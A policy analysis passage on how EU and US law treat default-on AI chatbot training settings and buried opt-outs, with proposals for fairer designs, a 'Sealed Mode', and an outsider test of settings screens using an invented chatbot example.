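The promise was also narrower than some coverage suggested. CPO Magazine's *X Chatbot to Exclude EU Data From AI Training* reported that X would drop EU data from Grok's training, but the DPC's account covers only public posts from about twelve weeks and doesn't mention conversations with Grok. In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Grok's control was still on by default when Christakis captured it in February 2026.

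### What the European regulators agreed about training

On the day the case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on personal data in AI models, including data that companies collect from their own users. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. In it, the EDPB accepts that legitimate interest can justify training, and gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of an interest that could qualify. National regulators must apply the legitimate interest test to each case.

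Much depends on whether people could reasonably expect the company to train on their data. The EDPB considers the relationship between the person and the company, the setting in which the company collected the data, and whether people know what happens to it. Mentioning training in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation. More than half of the weekly chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't know that a company could use their data to improve a model, which counts against a silent default. An awareness campaign or a pop-up like Claude's would help the company's case.

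The EDPB also lists measures that can tip the balance towards the company. One is an unconditional opt-out, which people can use before training starts without giving a reason. Another is a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on it, to give people time to object. These go further than the GDPR's ordinary right to object, under which people must give grounds relating to their own situation.

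If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the data and, in some cases, the model itself. Deleting the model is a heavy penalty for a badly placed switch, so a regulator would probably try a fine or a redesign first. But deletion is one of the few remedies that address the influence of users' chats on a finished model.

Christakis discusses another of the EDPB's points, about warnings that tell users not to share sensitive details. He writes that these warnings are an incomplete answer while the product keeps inviting users to share such details, and that they risk shifting responsibility onto users. OpenAI's request not to enter sensitive information is one such warning.

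### Meta's objection form

In May 2024 Meta told European users that it would start training AI on their public posts on 26 June, relying on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Users who wanted to object had to find a form and explain how the processing affected them. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries that Meta had made objecting needlessly difficult. On 14 June Meta paused the plan after requests from Ireland's DPC and Britain's data regulator.

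Britain was the first to let Meta resume. In September 2024 its regulator said that Meta had made it simpler to object and given people more time to do so. The regulator stressed that it had not approved the processing, and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would revive its EU plan and start training on 27 May. The plan now covered adults' public posts and comments as well as their questions to Meta AI. Meta sent notifications with a link to the objection form and promised to honour earlier objections. On 21 May the DPC listed the improvements it had obtained, including clearer notices, an easier form and a longer notice period. It told Meta to report in October on how well the measures worked, but did not ask it to switch to opt-in.

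Two days later a higher regional court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop the training. After a preliminary examination, the judges accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The ruling was interim, so another court could still decide differently after a full hearing.

The regulators accepted the default and used their influence to improve the objection form. That was probably reasonable, since they had a clearer legal basis for regulating how people object than for requiring the company to ask. But even a much easier form may reach only the people who read the notification. The regulators published no test of how many people would have refused if Meta had asked them plainly.

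The form also covers Europeans' chats with Meta AI, for which King and colleagues found no clear opt-out in the United States.

### A proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

EU governments want to settle the dispute over legitimate interest by naming AI in the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the data part on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

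The Council's new Article 88bis would let companies develop and run AI systems on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that companies already do this, but that the legal basis is disputed. He reads the article as keeping the balancing test, because the test is part of legitimate interest, and as applying the ordinary right to object to all AI processing, whichever legal ground a company uses.

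noyb's *AI* (2026) gives a far bleaker reading, under which the text simply presumes that an AI company's interest prevails. It complains that the Council's supposed safeguards repeat duties that already apply to any processing. noyb campaigns against the change, and its claim that companies could do "basically anything" goes too far if the balancing test survives. Its complaint about the safeguards is stronger. The Commission's 2025 draft promised people an unconditional right to object, whereas the Council refers to the existing one, which requires grounds relating to the person's situation. A company could again ask people to explain themselves, as Meta's first form did.

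Sensitive data would get its own exception. Health details could remain in training data only if they were there incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them. If it couldn't, it would have to keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. It is unclear how this would apply to chats. A company doesn't set out to collect blood tests, but it knows people will paste them in, so they may not count as incidental.

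The same package is stricter about cookies. Sites would have to let people refuse with one click, and couldn't ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. Either rule would help with prompts that ask to train AI on people's data, but the Council wrote both for cookie banners.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in October in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its factions were still far apart. Accounts of the Council vote conflict. noyb writes that Germany supported the change, while Cornelißen, citing the news site netzpolitik.org, lists Germany, Austria and Estonia as voting against the whole position. Both could be right, since Germany objected mainly over trade secrets and may have been content with the article on AI.

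### Does the ban on dark patterns reach chatbots?

The EU has a law against dark patterns, but it doesn't cover most chatbot settings. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely. The law defines a platform as a service that stores what users post and spreads it to the public. A private conversation with ChatGPT or Claude isn't public, so the article doesn't obviously apply.

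Article 25 of the Digital Services Act probably doesn't cover Grok's training control, even though the control is in the settings menu of X, which is a platform. The article excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's consumer law covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out, and the GDPR regulates the use of personal data. A policy brief by Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) concludes that the scope and enforcement of the Digital Services Act are insufficient against harmful design.

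According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the EU's AI Act puts minimal duties on chatbots unless they use explicitly manipulative practices.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would close much of the gap. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a consumer law that already applies to chatbot companies. The directive bans a list of practices outright, but regulators have to show that any other practice is unfair. Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and it covers every trader with an online interface. The proposal would also keep the directive's list and add a part for deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances. The Commission could add patterns to that part without a new law, and could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread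 infringements.

Consumer law protects economic decisions, and a company could argue that choosing a training setting on a free chatbot isn't one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point to a clause that weakens this defence by treating continued use of a service as a transactional decision. If a user would have left had they understood the setting, staying could then count as a transactional decision made under its influence.

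The blacklist of deceptive designs has ten entries, including deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). A training opt-out five menus down could fall under the first of these, though the word "deliberately" may bring back the problem of proving intent. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the list also includes pre-ticked add-ons, but these are extras that a shop adds to a purchase, so a preselected training switch probably doesn't count as one. EDRi (2026), the network of digital-rights groups that Domínguez de Olazábal advises, had asked in a February position paper for a ban on "misleading consent interfaces" and "hidden opt-outs" by name.

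The proposal is more cautious about defaults. For features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, companies would mostly have to offer an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission's decision also suggests that it would be unlikely to read a general ban on manipulation as forbidding default-on training.

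Companies would have a year to comply once the law was in force, and Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main federal tool is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

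*Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a 2022 FTC staff report, lists designs that obscure or subvert privacy choices among the main types of dark pattern. One of its examples is a 2017 case against Vizio, a maker of smart televisions. Vizio had turned on a setting called "Smart Interactivity" by default, with a vague description that mentioned programme offers and suggestions. The setting let the company record what people watched and pass the data to others. Vizio paid $2.2 million and had to get express consent in future.

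Vizio's label "Smart Interactivity" resembles "Better Answers" or "Improve the model for everyone". But Vizio gave viewing data to third parties, and its customers had no reason to think their televisions were tracking what they watched. OpenAI explains beside its switch that it trains on the user's content. A company that offered only the label would be at much greater legal risk.

Broken promises are the easiest cases for the FTC. Everalbum, a photo storage app, told users that it would apply facial recognition only if they turned it on, but according to the FTC, the feature was on by default for most of them and they could not turn it off. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the company delete the models it had built from users' photos. King and colleagues count three cases in which the FTC made companies delete both data and algorithms. They count no FTC privacy cases against large chatbot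 developers as of 2025.

A company can also break a promise by changing its terms. In a February 2024 blog post, FTC staff warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms. Anthropic's 2025 change and GitHub's 2026 change don't fit that description well, because both companies announced the change weeks ahead and limited it to new activity. Anthropic's rule that reopening an old conversation could make it training data comes closer, though the company disclosed that rule in its announcement.

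The FTC would have a stronger case against feedback exceptions. If a settings screen promises no training and only a help page mentions the exception, the FTC could argue that the screen misleads users. The company would reply that it had published the rule, but the FTC generally doesn't accept that fine print corrects a misleading headline claim.

If a company buries the opt-out but makes no false statement, the FTC would have to show that the design is unfair, which is harder to prove. The surveys help with one part of the test, since people can hardly avoid a use of their data that they don't know they can refuse. Injury is harder to show. The FTC can add up small harms to many people, but it would have to explain what someone loses when a model trains on their recipe questions. It would have a stronger case with stored medical chats and the September 2026 image leak. The company would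 then argue that the data makes the model better, and the FTC would have to show that the company could get most of that benefit by asking users for permission.

The FTC's largest dark-pattern case concerned a paid subscription. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, show a clear button for declining Prime, and make cancelling easy.

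Refusing training on ChatGPT's website also takes six clicks, but the law the FTC used to obtain the Amazon penalty doesn't apply. That law covers online subscriptions that charge people until they cancel, and a training setting involves no charge. Without it, the FTC has to use its general power, under which it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation.

### California's equal-choice rule and its gap

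California has the clearest American rule on the design of privacy choices. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act regulations, the route to the more private option can't be longer, harder or slower than the route to the less private one. A "yes" button that is larger or more eye-catching than "no" breaks the rule. So does a choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later", because it gives no way to refuse. An interface can be a dark pattern even if the company didn't intend it, and agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent.

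Claude's pop-up would have struggled with this, because refusing took an extra click and the only visible alternative to "Accept" was "Not now".

California enforces the rule. In March 2025 its privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500, partly because the cookie tool on Honda's website required two steps to refuse cookies and one to accept them. In May it fined the clothing company Todd Snyder $345,178 after the opt-out on its website had failed for 40 days. The company blamed the outside firm that supplied its privacy tool, but the regulator rejected that excuse. In October California's attorney general reached a $530,000 settlement with the streaming service Sling TV over an opt-out that was hard to find and use.

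All three cases concerned sending personal data to other companies, mostly for advertising. California's right to opt out covers selling data and "sharing" it, which in this law means disclosing it to third parties for targeted advertising. A company that trains its own model on its users' chats isn't selling or sharing data in this sense. As King and colleagues note, the law doesn't prohibit collecting personal data. The equal-choice rule applies to the rights the law grants and to consent where the law requires it, and an ordinary training switch doesn't clearly involve either one.

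The law might still apply in some cases. A company might be selling data if it gets something valuable in return for passing prompts to another firm that may train on them. Cursor's rule on passing prompts to model providers while Privacy Mode is off could raise that question. Californians can also limit some uses of sensitive information such as health details. But the law exempts data that a company doesn't use to infer things about the person, and AI companies would surely claim the exemption.

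The most promising route is the requirement that companies get consent before using data in ways people wouldn't reasonably expect. The attorney general relied on a similar principle in a $1.55 million settlement in July 2025 with Healthline, a health website that had shared with advertisers the titles of articles suggesting a reader's diagnosis. If a court decided that chatbot users don't expect their chats to be used for training, the company would need their consent, and the equal-choice rule would apply to the prompt. Companies would answer that training on chats is now common practice and that their policies disclose it.

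Elsewhere in the country, King and colleagues counted 19 more states with consumer privacy laws by 2025, and judged California's to be the broadest.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry it began over the summer. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

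The FTC's inquiry could reach training defaults and their exceptions, because these appear in privacy policies. But there is no public evidence that the agency is examining opt-out screens, and the inquiry reportedly focuses on incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. The subpoenas don't mean that the FTC has found a violation, though its lawyers could obtain figures that outsiders lack, such as how many people open the data controls and how many change the setting.

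The table applies these regimes to three designs for a training control in a consumer chatbot. Several entries are predictions, because few regulators or courts have ruled on training switches.

| Regime | Pre-ticked consent | Default-on with clear notice | Buried opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the company relies on consent | Forbidden | Forbidden, because silence is not consent | Forbidden, because withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing |
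| GDPR, if it relies on legitimate interest | The tick has no effect as consent; the balancing test decides | Allowed if it passes the test and people can object; doubtful for health data | Probably forbidden as unfair and as an obstacle to objecting |
| Council's Article 88bis (proposed) | As under legitimate interest | On firmer legal ground than now | Still open to challenge, since the right to object stays |
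| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Does not clearly reach private chatbots | Does not clearly reach private chatbots | Does not clearly reach private chatbots |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Forbidden if it manipulates users; not clearly on the blacklist | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden if refusing is deliberately complicated |
| FTC's general power | Risky if the label hides the use | Allowed if the notice is accurate and breaks no earlier promise | Possibly unfair; untested for training |
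| California | Not valid where the law requires consent, which training may not | Not clearly covered | Forbidden for sale and sharing; not clearly covered for training |

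## What designs let people choose, and how can a settings screen be tested?

A company lets people choose when it asks a plain question, makes both answers equally easy to give and keeps to the answer. Most of the changes this requires are small, and some AI products already have one or two of them. An outsider with a dozen accounts can check nearly everything except whether the company follows the user's choice.

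### Rebuilding Pellow

Pellow's designers could start fixing the invented chatbot's faults with an active choice. In place of the switch and the blue "Accept and continue" button, new users would see the question "May we train our models on your chats?" above two buttons of the same size and colour, "Yes" and "No". Either button opens the app, so agreeing is no longer the quickest way in. If someone closes the app without answering, Pellow should not train on their chats. Button order has a small effect on answers, which Pellow could cancel out across all users by putting "Yes" first for a random half of them.

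Pellow could also favour refusal with "bright patterns", as Graßl and colleagues called the reversed designs in their second experiment. These protect people who click without reading, but they also steer people, so Pellow would learn little about what its users want. It would learn more from an active choice.

The amount of detail in the question also affects what people choose. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, people accept cookies more often when a notice offers a simple yes or no instead of finer-grained options. One question about all chats would therefore probably get more yeses than separate questions about text, voice and files. Neither version is perfectly neutral. Pellow could ask the single question and let people give separate answers on the settings page.

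Next, Pellow should stop deleting the chat history of people who refuse training. ChatGPT stopped doing this in 2024. Separating training from retention is harder, because a company that trains on a chat has to store it until the training run. Christakis recommends that the retention period not depend on the training choice. A company could satisfy this rule by keeping everybody's chats for five years, so the rule also needs a maximum retention period.

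If someone who has refused training rates an answer, Pellow could record the rating and then ask whether to attach the conversation. Claude Code's survey works roughly like this. Christakis would also accept a clear, unavoidable notice before the company uses a rated conversation for training, but a separate question is better because the user can still send the rating without the conversation.

One switch should control one decision. Google's "Enable Telemetry" switch in Antigravity breaks this rule by covering both crash reports and code, and Codex breaks it by splitting the training choice across two settings. But separating everything would leave people with too many settings. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, October 2026) counted 48 documented privacy controls for ChatGPT and 38 for Claude's apps. Christakis wants separate choices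 for training, product analytics and safety, but says he is not asking for very fine-grained settings. A workable rule is one main switch for each purpose, with the kinds of data listed underneath.

Pellow could also show a dated record under the switch, such as "Off since 4 March 2026, changed on your phone", with earlier changes below. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, quotes a user whose privacy settings kept reverting after app updates and who had started writing down each change and its date. This is one person's account of apps in general, but a dated record would have settled many of the September 2026 complaints that ChatGPT's training switch had turned itself back on.

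A record helps only people who look at it, so Pellow should also email users whenever the setting changes, as banks do when somebody changes the address on an account. A user who checks every six months could then find out about a reset the same day, instead of after three months on average.

### A control beside the conversation

A control can also appear while people are using the chatbot. Nezhad and colleagues tested this in 2025 with ten computer science students at a public university in the north-eastern United States. (Christakis's footnotes wrongly credit the study to Lee and colleagues.) The researchers built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and gave the students ordinary tasks, such as classifying emails and searching a housing contract. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers, but the researchers didn't mention privacy beforehand.

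Each student used the ordinary interface in one session and a version with a privacy panel in another, one to four days later. The panel opened beside the chat when a student tried to send any of six kinds of personal detail. It listed the details and offered to remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with fake ones. Two buttons led to ChatGPT's own controls for training and memory. Students could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

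In the first session nobody looked for either control, although both were in the usual settings menu. With the panel, eight of the ten students noticed the controls, five used at least one, and four opted out of training. Because the sample was so small, the true opt-out rate among similar students could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

Two students' choices show the panel's limits. One said "I would opt out of this", opened the setting from the panel, read ChatGPT's description and left training on, apparently because of the wording. Another opted out and then stopped removing personal details from messages, reasoning that the company would lose a lot of money if it trained on the messages after promising not to. The student may be right about training, but opting out does not stop storage or safety reviews, so a visible control can make people less careful about other risks.

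The study can't show how much of the effect came from the location of the buttons. The panel session always came second, so students had more practice by then and may have guessed that the study was about privacy. The panel also showed a warning about sensitive details just before the opt-out, and that warning alone might have led some of them to open the settings. The students were also handling invented data while a researcher watched by video call.

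The effect may not last once the panel is gone. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, surveyed the same students at least a week later and found that they recalled little about opting out. This favours a permanent link beside the chat over a one-off lesson. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of chatbots that conduct interviews, also mentions the risk that reminders during a conversation discourage people from speaking freely. For example, someone describing symptoms may leave out an important one.

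### Would more prompts tire people out?

Cookie notices are the best evidence for this objection. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by the German firm Bitkom Research, in which 76% were annoyed by the notices and only 34% thought cookie settings were important. *Nobody should control the end user* (2025), a study of Indian internet users, cites earlier research in which tired people came to accept cookies automatically. A company could fairly argue that people would respond to a training prompt in the same way.

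However, two things make cookie notices especially tiring, and a training prompt can avoid both. Each website asks separately, whereas somebody who uses five AI products would answer only five training prompts. Cookie notices also tend to make refusing harder than accepting. *Senseful Consense* cites a study of the 500 top German websites, in which 86% of the notices with a "reject" option used visual nudges towards accepting. People may be tired partly because they have to look for the reject option each time.

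Frequency alone may matter less than the objection assumes, since more frequent notices made no difference in Farronato and colleagues' experiment. But the experiment lasted only about a week, so it can't rule out fatigue that builds up over years.

The objection is stronger against a panel that opens whenever a message contains a name. Nezhad and colleagues suggest letting users set standing preferences, such as always removing social security numbers and never asking about names. Pellow could do the same for training without interrupting anyone, by showing a small label beside the chat, such as "Training: off", that opens the setting when tapped.

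A signal could replace many prompts. Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that sends every website an instruction not to sell or share the user's data. Kochar and colleagues explain that an earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because companies could ignore it, whereas the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have enforced Global Privacy Control. California will require every browser to include it from 2027. The setting doesn't cover a company that trains on its own users' chats, but a similar "do not train" signal could. Kochar and colleagues also built eight prototypes that pass privacy preferences between AI agents, where the problem is harder because an agent may hand data to other companies' agents that the user has never heard of. A signal would still need a default, so the dispute over defaults would shift to browser and phone makers.

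### Two sets of recommendations

Christakis makes ten recommendations to chatbot providers:

1. Let users keep their full history with training off, and don't tie retention to the training choice.
2. Separate training, analytics and safety in the controls, and don't let a rating override a refusal.
3. Publish what the company does to stop models from reproducing users' text, and how much risk remains.
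4. Tell users on the screen that people may read some chats, and how long the company keeps those chats.
5. Where feasible, tell users when a chat goes to a human reviewer, or give them a log of access.
6. Offer a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive conversations.
7. Work out which laws apply before putting adverts in chats, and leave the adverts out if they can't be made compatible with privacy and trust.
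8. Say which teams and contractors can read whole chats, and which see only edited or summarised data.
9. Tell users at the moment the chatbot shares data with another service, and let them stop it.
10. Keep running the service separate from improving it, both in the controls and in the explanations.

He describes these as a starting point that needs testing. The fifth would be the hardest to carry out because a notice could warn someone under investigation for abuse, though a delayed notice might solve this.

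None of the ten involves making training opt-in, so a provider could adopt them all and still train on the chats of everyone who never opens the settings. Joshi and colleagues want companies to collect only the data that the requested service needs, and to use opt-in controls for anything more, including training. When a company changes its data practices, they want users to have time to adjust their settings or delete data before the new terms apply. Time to delete matters because changing a setting may leave old chats in storage.

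Christakis is more specific on other points. The privacy recommendations from Joshi and colleagues don't mention ratings or staff who read chats, so a company could follow them while keeping a feedback exception. The two sets work well together because opt-in protects people who do nothing, and Christakis's rules ensure that a refusal covers what people expect.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes a Sealed Mode for conversations in which exposure would do unusual harm. His example is a separate entrance in the app labelled "Health & Wellbeing — Sealed Mode". The company would not train on these conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions defined in advance. It would not show adverts in them or use them to choose adverts elsewhere. It would delete the chats quickly and keep only short-term security logs.

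Staff could not pick sealed chats for routine quality checks. Human reviewers could open a sealed chat only under written criteria, and a permanent log would record who had opened it. With the user's permission, the chatbot could keep a health profile with details such as medicines and allergies, for use only inside the sealed area. Users could view or delete the profile at any time.

Temporary chats also stay out of training, but the chatbot forgets the allergy by the next conversation, and companies rarely promise that staff won't sample these chats. Sealed Mode would keep the memory while restricting the company's access to it.

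Christakis wants the technology to enforce as much of this as possible, so that users depend less on promises. At a minimum, the company would encrypt sealed chats and store them separately. It could go further with confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip processes data that the machine's operator can't read. Apple has used a system of this kind for AI requests since 2024, and Meta launched one for WhatsApp in 2025. An independent party would still have to check the claims. Christakis considers technical standards and certification by regulators, but doesn't choose between them.

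One objection to Sealed Mode is that people would use it to hide abuse. Christakis answers that the chatbot could refuse unrelated requests in the sealed area, and that automated checks could still look for imminent self-harm and some kinds of abuse. This would stop some misuse, but it would also cause trouble for honest users. In one of his examples, a person has had headaches for three weeks, hasn't told their wife because her mother is ill, and can't afford a specialist until next month. Because the question involves health, family and money, a strict filter might refuse the part the person most needs to discuss.

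Christakis accepts that his proposals could cost money, slow the chatbot down, remove features or, in some cases, make the model worse. He asks companies to keep these drawbacks small and state them openly. Making chats harder for staff to read also makes it harder for a person to step in during a crisis. Users would have to choose the sealed area before typing, as they do with temporary chats. If a conversation turned sensitive later, the chatbot could offer to move it, but the company would already have the first sensitive message.

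Sealed Mode also carries a political risk, because a company that offers it could argue that it is free to use everything outside the sealed area. Sealed Mode would work best alongside opt-in training, as extra protection for a few conversations.

### A test that an outsider can run

A journalist, consumer group or regulator can test a training control in six steps:

1. Open new accounts on the phone app and the website, and record whether training is on before touching anything. Take dated screenshots, because settings change often.
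2. Count the taps needed to agree and to refuse, both at sign-up and later, starting from the chat screen. Then ask a few people who have never used the product to find the control, and note where they go wrong.
3. Show the screen to people outside the project and ask what the setting does.
4. Refuse training. Then update the app, sign out and back in, add a second device and change plans, checking the switch after each step.
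5. Read the help pages and privacy policy for exceptions, such as ratings, safety flags, voice and files, and check whether the settings screen mentions them.
6. Repeat the test after a few months, and in another country if possible.

The third step can follow *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of people who use ChatGPT at work. Participants marked statements about ChatGPT's data use, including one on the training default, as true, wrong or unsure. The "unsure" option is useful because it separates people who are guessing from people who have misunderstood.

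The fifth step can follow the method of Kochar and colleagues, who read the documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies and listed every control that limits a data practice. An AI model fetched the pages, a second AI agent checked them, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They found a documented training opt-out in 18 of 29 products.

Suppose a consumer group runs the test on the rebuilt Pellow with 12 accounts and a panel of 60 people. All the numbers are invented.

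| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Default | Six phone accounts get the yes-or-no question; six website accounts never see it and start with training on |
| Steps at sign-up, phone | One tap to agree, one to refuse |
| Steps later | One tap to agree, through a banner; three to refuse |
| Meaning of the label | 39 of 60 people know that it covers training on their chats; 25 of 60 think that refusing also removes old chats from the model |
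| After an update, a new sign-in or a second device | Training stays off on all 12 accounts |
| After moving from a paid plan to the free one | Training is back on in 2 of 12 accounts |
| Exceptions | Three in the help pages, one on the settings screen |

The redesign looks good on a phone, and a reviewer who tested it with only one phone account would probably have passed it. The worst fault is on the website, where Pellow starts training on users' data without asking them. Pellow could fix that quickly, along with the banner and the missing exceptions.

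The results on resets need more care. Two resets in 12 accounts are enough to prove that changing plans can turn training back on, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 45%. The clean results prove less than they seem to. If a tester sees no resets in $n$ accounts, the highest rate that is still reasonably likely (at the usual 95% level) is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an update resets the settings on none of 12 test accounts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the reset rate is still 22%, so the update could be resetting one account in five. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 accounts with no resets. A small test can therefore catch a common fault but can't rule out a rare one. The company's own logs would be much better evidence.

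The six steps don't show whether the screen changes people's answers. To find out, the group could show Pellow's real prompt to half of a new panel and a neutral one to the other half, then compare how many agree. It would need about 90 people in each half to reliably detect a gap of 20 percentage points. The answers would still be less trustworthy than those of real users, because the choice wouldn't affect the panel's own chats.

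### What the test cannot show

Testing a settings screen can't show whether the company honours the choice. Studies have found that many websites continue to collect data after visitors refuse, according to the review *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026). Researchers could discover this because cookies appear in the visitor's own browser, but AI training happens on the company's servers, where outsiders can't look.

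A tester could check whether a company honours refusals by putting a distinctive invented passage in chats on accounts that had refused training, then asking the next model to complete it. Christakis notes that an outsider trying to extract someone's private chats usually lacks a known opening line to start from, but here the tester would have written it. A correct completion would be strong evidence that the company had broken its promise, but a failed one would mean very little, because models seldom memorise text that appears only a few times in their training data.

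Outside events, such as court orders, can also override a user's choice, and a test of the settings screen would not detect this. In 2025, a court hearing the *New York Times* lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve user data even if users had chosen to delete it, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models.

Only an auditor with access to the company's systems could settle whether chats from people who refused were kept out of the training data, and the choice of sample would be important. If the auditor checked 300 chats from the training data and none came from accounts that had refused, that would suggest such chats made up less than about 1% of the data. But if people who refused wrote 7% of all chats, that 1% could still include about 13% of everything they wrote. The chats would also be hard to trace if the company had already removed the account details.

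A better test would be to search the training data for text matching 300 chats from accounts that had refused training. If the search found no matches, fewer than about 1% of those users' chats had probably gone into training. Software could do the matching, so the auditor would not need to read anyone's conversations.
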